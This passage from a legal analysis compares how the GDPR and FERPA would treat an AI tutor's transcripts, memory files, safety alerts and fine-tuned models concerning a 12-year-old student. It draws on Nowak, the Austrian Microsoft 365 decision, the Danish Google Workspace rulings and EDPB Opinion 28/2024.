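The tutor's replies resemble the examiner's comments. When the software asks her to draw both fractions and look again, it is responding to her mistake. The judges counted opinions and assessments as personal data, and their test doesn't require a human to have written them. The GDPR therefore gives her more than COPPA, which covers only her side of the conversation. But the judges also held that exam questions are not a candidate's personal data. The tutor's stock of fraction problems therefore isn't her personal data, though a record of which problems the software gave her probably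 is.

The memory file is an even easier case because it consists of statements about her, which the software stores so that it can treat her differently from other students.

Her remark about the divorce relates to her and both her parents. The judges accepted that one piece of information can be several people's personal data, so her father might ask in his own name for what she wrote about him. The school would have to consider her interests before answering, because under the GDPR a person's right to a copy must not harm the rights of others.

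The Irish government and the Commissioner had argued that calling a script personal data would bring rights of access and correction, which they thought unsuitable for exams. The European court replied that these consequences couldn't affect the classification. It kept the definition broad and limited the rights. In *Owasso* and the Nevada email case, by contrast, American judges read "education record" narrowly, partly because a broad reading would require hearings and access logs.

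### What a student can correct or erase

A candidate can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers after the exam. The CJEU judged the accuracy of data by the purpose of collecting it. An exam is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time, including the mistakes. The candidate could demand a correction if the institute had mixed up two scripts, lost some of the cover sheets so that the answers were incomplete, or recorded a comment that didn't match the examiner's actual evaluation.

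So the girl can't have 2/5 changed to 5/6. She could ask for a correction if her brother had typed the answers while she was logged in.

It makes more sense to judge the note that she is "anxious about math" by its purpose than by the test for an examiner's comment, which is accurate if it reflects what the examiner concluded. If a court applied that test to software, every note would be accurate simply because the program had generated it. The company keeps the note to decide how to teach her, and a false note defeats that purpose, so her parents would have a good argument for changing it. They wouldn't have to overcome the deference that American schools get on academic judgments.

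The judges also thought a candidate might be able to have a script destroyed once the exam was over and nobody could challenge the result. Tutoring has no such end point, but most transcripts are no longer useful once the school year ends. A summary that the company keeps for as long as the account exists would be hard to defend, unless the school could explain why a teacher would need it years later.

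### The student who asked for her Microsoft data

In 2018, an Austrian secondary school chose Microsoft 365 Education, a package that includes Word and Teams. The education ministry had offered it to schools under a framework agreement with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. In August and October 2023, a student's father asked for all the data that the software had processed about her.

He didn't get a complete answer from anyone. The school and the ministry gave him general information about the software, and Microsoft told him to ask whoever operated it for the school. In June 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for the student against the school, the regional education directorate, the ministry and Microsoft Corporation, the American parent company.

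The school and the ministry told Austria's data protection authority that Microsoft was a processor, but that it used some data for its own "legitimate business activities." Microsoft replied that the processor was its Irish subsidiary and that the parent company was only a subcontractor. The parent company didn't attend the hearing in January 2025, and officials questioned its representatives separately in April. At the hearing, the ministry couldn't explain which cookies (small files that a website stores on a user's device) the software used, or what Microsoft meant by "business modeling" in its list of activities. The authority got the impression that Microsoft hadn't disclosed everything when it negotiated the framework agreement.

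On October 9, 2025, the authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found that the school and the ministry were joint controllers for the use of the software. The regional directorate had played no part and had no obligations to the student. Microsoft Corporation was a controller for the data it used for its own purposes, including internal reporting, business modeling, fighting fraud and improving energy efficiency. The authority didn't accept that only the Irish subsidiary was responsible, because the parent company develops the product and sets the group's policies.

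All three had violated the student's right of access. The school and the ministry had also failed to tell her in advance what the software would do with her data. The Datenschutzbehörde gave them ten weeks to produce everything about her, including files, messages, log data and details of what they had passed to Microsoft. They couldn't refuse by saying they lacked access to some of it, because Microsoft had a duty to help them.

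The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to hand over the data it had used for its own purposes and to explain those purposes in language the student could follow. It required greater clarity because she was a minor. Microsoft also had to tell her whether it had sent her data to other companies, including LinkedIn and OpenAI. Those two names appeared in technical logs from her account, but the authority made no finding that her data had reached either company.

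She won less on deletion. The authority saw nothing unlawful in processing her data purely for school purposes. It ordered all three to look for data from technically unnecessary cookies, which they had used without her consent, and to delete any such data.

Microsoft appealed on November 11, 2025. According to noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, the matter was still pending in January 2026, so the findings about Microsoft could change.

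On January 21, 2026, the same authority ruled on a second complaint and gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using unnecessary cookies. The group noyb (2026) announced this as an order to stop tracking "school children," although the order it described protects only the student who complained. Microsoft told AFP that it was reviewing the decision.

The October ruling can be applied fairly directly to chatbots, although neither decision concerned one. The order covers messages, so the school would presumably have had to give the student any chat she had with Copilot through her school account. If the girl's school in Vienna and the tutoring company each referred her father to the other, he could demand the whole transcript from the school and, from the company, anything it had used for its own purposes. In the United States, he would have no FERPA claim against the company if the school did nothing.

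### Denmark's limits on what Google may do with student data

Danish municipalities run most of the country's public schools, and many gave students Google Chromebooks. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority banned the town of Elsinore from using Google Workspace because of problems with the town's risk assessment and with transfers of data outside the EU. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, summarized the ban in *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022).

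The Danish authority, Datatilsynet, then looked at how Google used the data for itself. In January 2024, it decided that 53 municipalities had no legal basis for some of the purposes for which they gave Google students' data, and told them to comply by August 1 (Datatilsynet, 2024). This objection was narrower than the one in Elsinore. The municipalities could let Google run the service, but the law that allowed them to teach children didn't allow them to supply Google with data for everything else it wanted to do.

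The municipalities' national association negotiated for all 53, and Google agreed to stop processing the data for its own "derived purposes," according to an official answer to Folketinget, the Danish parliament. On July 10 the authority said the agreement satisfied its order. The news outlet DKNYT reported that the municipalities still needed clearer contract terms, had to keep track of what Google was doing as the contract changed, and had to switch off services that sent data to countries with inadequate protection. The authority had asked the European board how much municipalities must document about a vendor's subcontractors, a question that would matter for any tutor built on another company's model.

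In January 2026 the authority seriously criticized 51 municipalities for acquiring the product without first carrying out the necessary assessments. A school authority can't lawfully buy and use a product if it can't find out what the product does with personal data, according to *Nytt om personvern* (2026), a roundup in the Norwegian legal journal Lov&Data. Los Angeles would have struggled to meet that standard if its chatbot was sending prompts to companies and servers that the district didn't know about.

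Iceland, which also applies the GDPR, fined the town of Kópavogur €19,907 in a similar case. Investigators found that Google had processed students' data for its own purposes as well as on the town's instructions, according to the EDPB's *Icelandic SA*.

In Denmark and Iceland, the authorities acted against the municipalities and left them to deal with Google. This can work when customers negotiate together, as the Danish municipalities did, but a small town negotiating alone has much less leverage and has to pay the fine.

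### Training a tutor on European students' chats

A company needs a legal ground to fine-tune its tutor on the girl's chats. A public school can usually justify the tutoring itself as part of its public task of teaching. If the school asks the company to adapt the tutor to its own students' mistakes, the company may still be acting as a processor under that ground. But a company that wants a better product to sell elsewhere is pursuing its own purpose, much as Microsoft was with business modeling, and needs its own legal ground.

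Consent is one possibility, but it must be freely given, and a student who has to use the tutor for class cannot easily refuse. When a company relies on consent for an online service that it offers directly to children, a parent must give or authorize that consent for a child under 16. Countries may lower that age, but not below 13, so at 12 the girl is too young to consent on her own anywhere in the EU. The company would also need to let her parents withdraw their consent.

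The alternative is what the GDPR calls legitimate interests. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board accepted that companies can sometimes train AI models on this basis. The company must have a real and lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Under the GDPR, this balancing needs particular care when those people are children.

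The Board considered people's reasonable expectations relevant. A 12-year-old who tells a school's AI tutor why her homework is missing probably doesn't expect a company to use her explanation to build a product. A notice on the company's website wouldn't do much to change that. The company would have a better case if it used only the arithmetic from her chats, told families beforehand in plain language, and let them refuse without giving a reason.

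The GDPR also bars the company from using the chats in ways that are incompatible with the purpose for which the school collected them. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the two purposes are connected, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the student. In *Nowak*, the court said that a candidate has a legitimate interest in stopping the use of exam answers outside the exam, especially their publication or transfer to others. A student could make the same argument against the use of her tutoring chats for purposes other than learning.

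Removing names first doesn't avoid these rules altogether. Microsoft told the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, that it produced statistics only from data with coded identifiers. The authority answered that Microsoft had to receive the student's data before it could remove the link to her, and that removing the link is also processing. A tutoring company would therefore need a legal ground for removing the links between transcripts and students, though that would usually be easier to justify than training on the originals.

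### Chats with a code in place of a name

The tutoring company might replace each student's name with a random code, keep the list that matches codes to names, and send only the coded chats to a model provider. In September 2025 the Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and it hadn't told the commenters that it would do so.

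The Court held that a comment expressing someone's personal opinion relates to its author, with no need for further analysis. But coded comments are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. They remained personal data for the agency, but might not have been for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way of finding out who wrote them. The agency's duty to tell commenters who would receive their comments depended on its own position when it collected them, so it couldn't rely on Deloitte's inability to identify them. The case concerned a parallel law for EU institutions that defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

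The school would therefore still have to tell the girl's family about the model provider, even if the provider saw only a code in place of her account details. The provider might be able to show that the GDPR didn't apply to it, but that would be difficult if the chats contained a remark about her father or her teacher's name, because the code doesn't replace what she typed.

### Whether a trained model is anonymous

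The Board also rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous because it contains only numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract information about people in the training data directly from the model and that a user could obtain such information through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

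The company would have to document its answer. A test with invented remarks planted in the training file would be useful evidence, but the authority would also want to know how the company had chosen and cleaned the data, and who could access the model.

Under the Board's approach, a model trained on data from thousands of students could contain the girl's personal data if it could reproduce her sentence about the night at her father's, although under FERPA the same model is ordinarily not any student's education record.

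If the company had trained the model unlawfully, the result would depend on what the model retained and who was using it. The Board described three situations:

- The model still contains personal data, and the company that trained it goes on using it. The authority has to decide, case by case, how far the original violation makes the later use unlawful too.
- The model still contains personal data, and another company puts it into a product. That company should have made an appropriate check on how the developer trained the model before relying on it.
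- The company has made the model truly anonymous, and using it involves no personal data. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier violation shouldn't make that use unlawful.

In the third situation, an authority could still punish the unlawful training. The Board also said authorities may order a company to delete training data or, if a lesser step isn't enough, the model itself. The opinion guides national authorities and isn't a court ruling, so a company could contest such an order.

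The Edmodo settlement was stricter in one respect. Its deletion requirement made no exception for a model that had retained nothing about a child, whereas a European tutoring company might keep its model if it could prove the model was anonymous.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One amendment would specify in the definition of personal data that information doesn't count as personal data for an organization that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. Another would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, unless the interests of the people concerned, especially children, outweigh the companies' own. People would have an unconditional right to object to this use of their data.

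The German research network DFN (2026) still listed the changes as planned reforms in February 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the text before it becomes law, and they can amend it.

The first amendment would help a model provider that receives coded chats more than the tutoring company, which knows whose account each chat belongs to. The second would give the company a stronger argument that training is allowed in principle, but the company would still have to justify using a 12-year-old's conversations.

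### The same session under both laws

| Item | Under the GDPR | Under FERPA |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Transcript | Her personal data, including the tutor's replies | Depends on whether someone "maintained" it for the school |
| (b) Dashboard summary | Her personal data | A better candidate than the transcript, especially if teachers rely on it |
| (c) Memory file | Her personal data, including wrong inferences | Clearly about her, but Nevada's intent test could exclude it |
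| (d) Safety alert | Her personal data, and perhaps her parents' | An education record once a counselor files it |
| (e) Telemetry | Personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to her | Possibly, while it identifies her |
| (f) Fine-tuned model | May contain her personal data unless the risk of extraction is insignificant | Ordinarily not her record |

The school in Vienna would have one month to answer an access request, with up to two more if the request was complicated. FERPA allows 45 days. For most families, a bigger difference is that a European school must tell students what it collects even if no one asks. So her parents should learn that a memory file exists before she has one, although the Austrian student's family learned about the cookies only by investigating.

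The GDPR gives these rights to the girl, and her parents exercise them for her while she is too young to do so, whereas FERPA gives them to the parents. If she told the tutor that a parent had hit her, a European school could argue that a request from that parent wasn't made on her behalf, and that giving the parent a copy would harm her. National law would affect how strong that argument was, but an American school has no comparable argument under FERPA.

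She also has a right to erasure, which FERPA doesn't give her. But the school can refuse while it needs the data for its public task or has a legal duty to keep it. If the company was training its own product on her chats without a valid legal basis, she would have a much stronger claim to have them deleted.

The two laws differ most in their remedies against the company. Under the GDPR, an authority can give orders directly to a vendor that acts as a controller, and fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A student can also sue for compensation if a violation harmed her. Enforcement can be slow, however. The Austrian student's father first asked for her data in August 2023 and won a decision more than two years later, and Microsoft then appealed it.

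American students have to sue under laws other than FERPA. Four of them have brought a proposed class action against Microsoft in a Washington state court over data from school products including Microsoft 365 and Minecraft Education. Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* reports that Microsoft has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law overrides some of the claims and that the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Austrian student did not have to prove such an expectation to see her data, because she only had to show that the data were about her.
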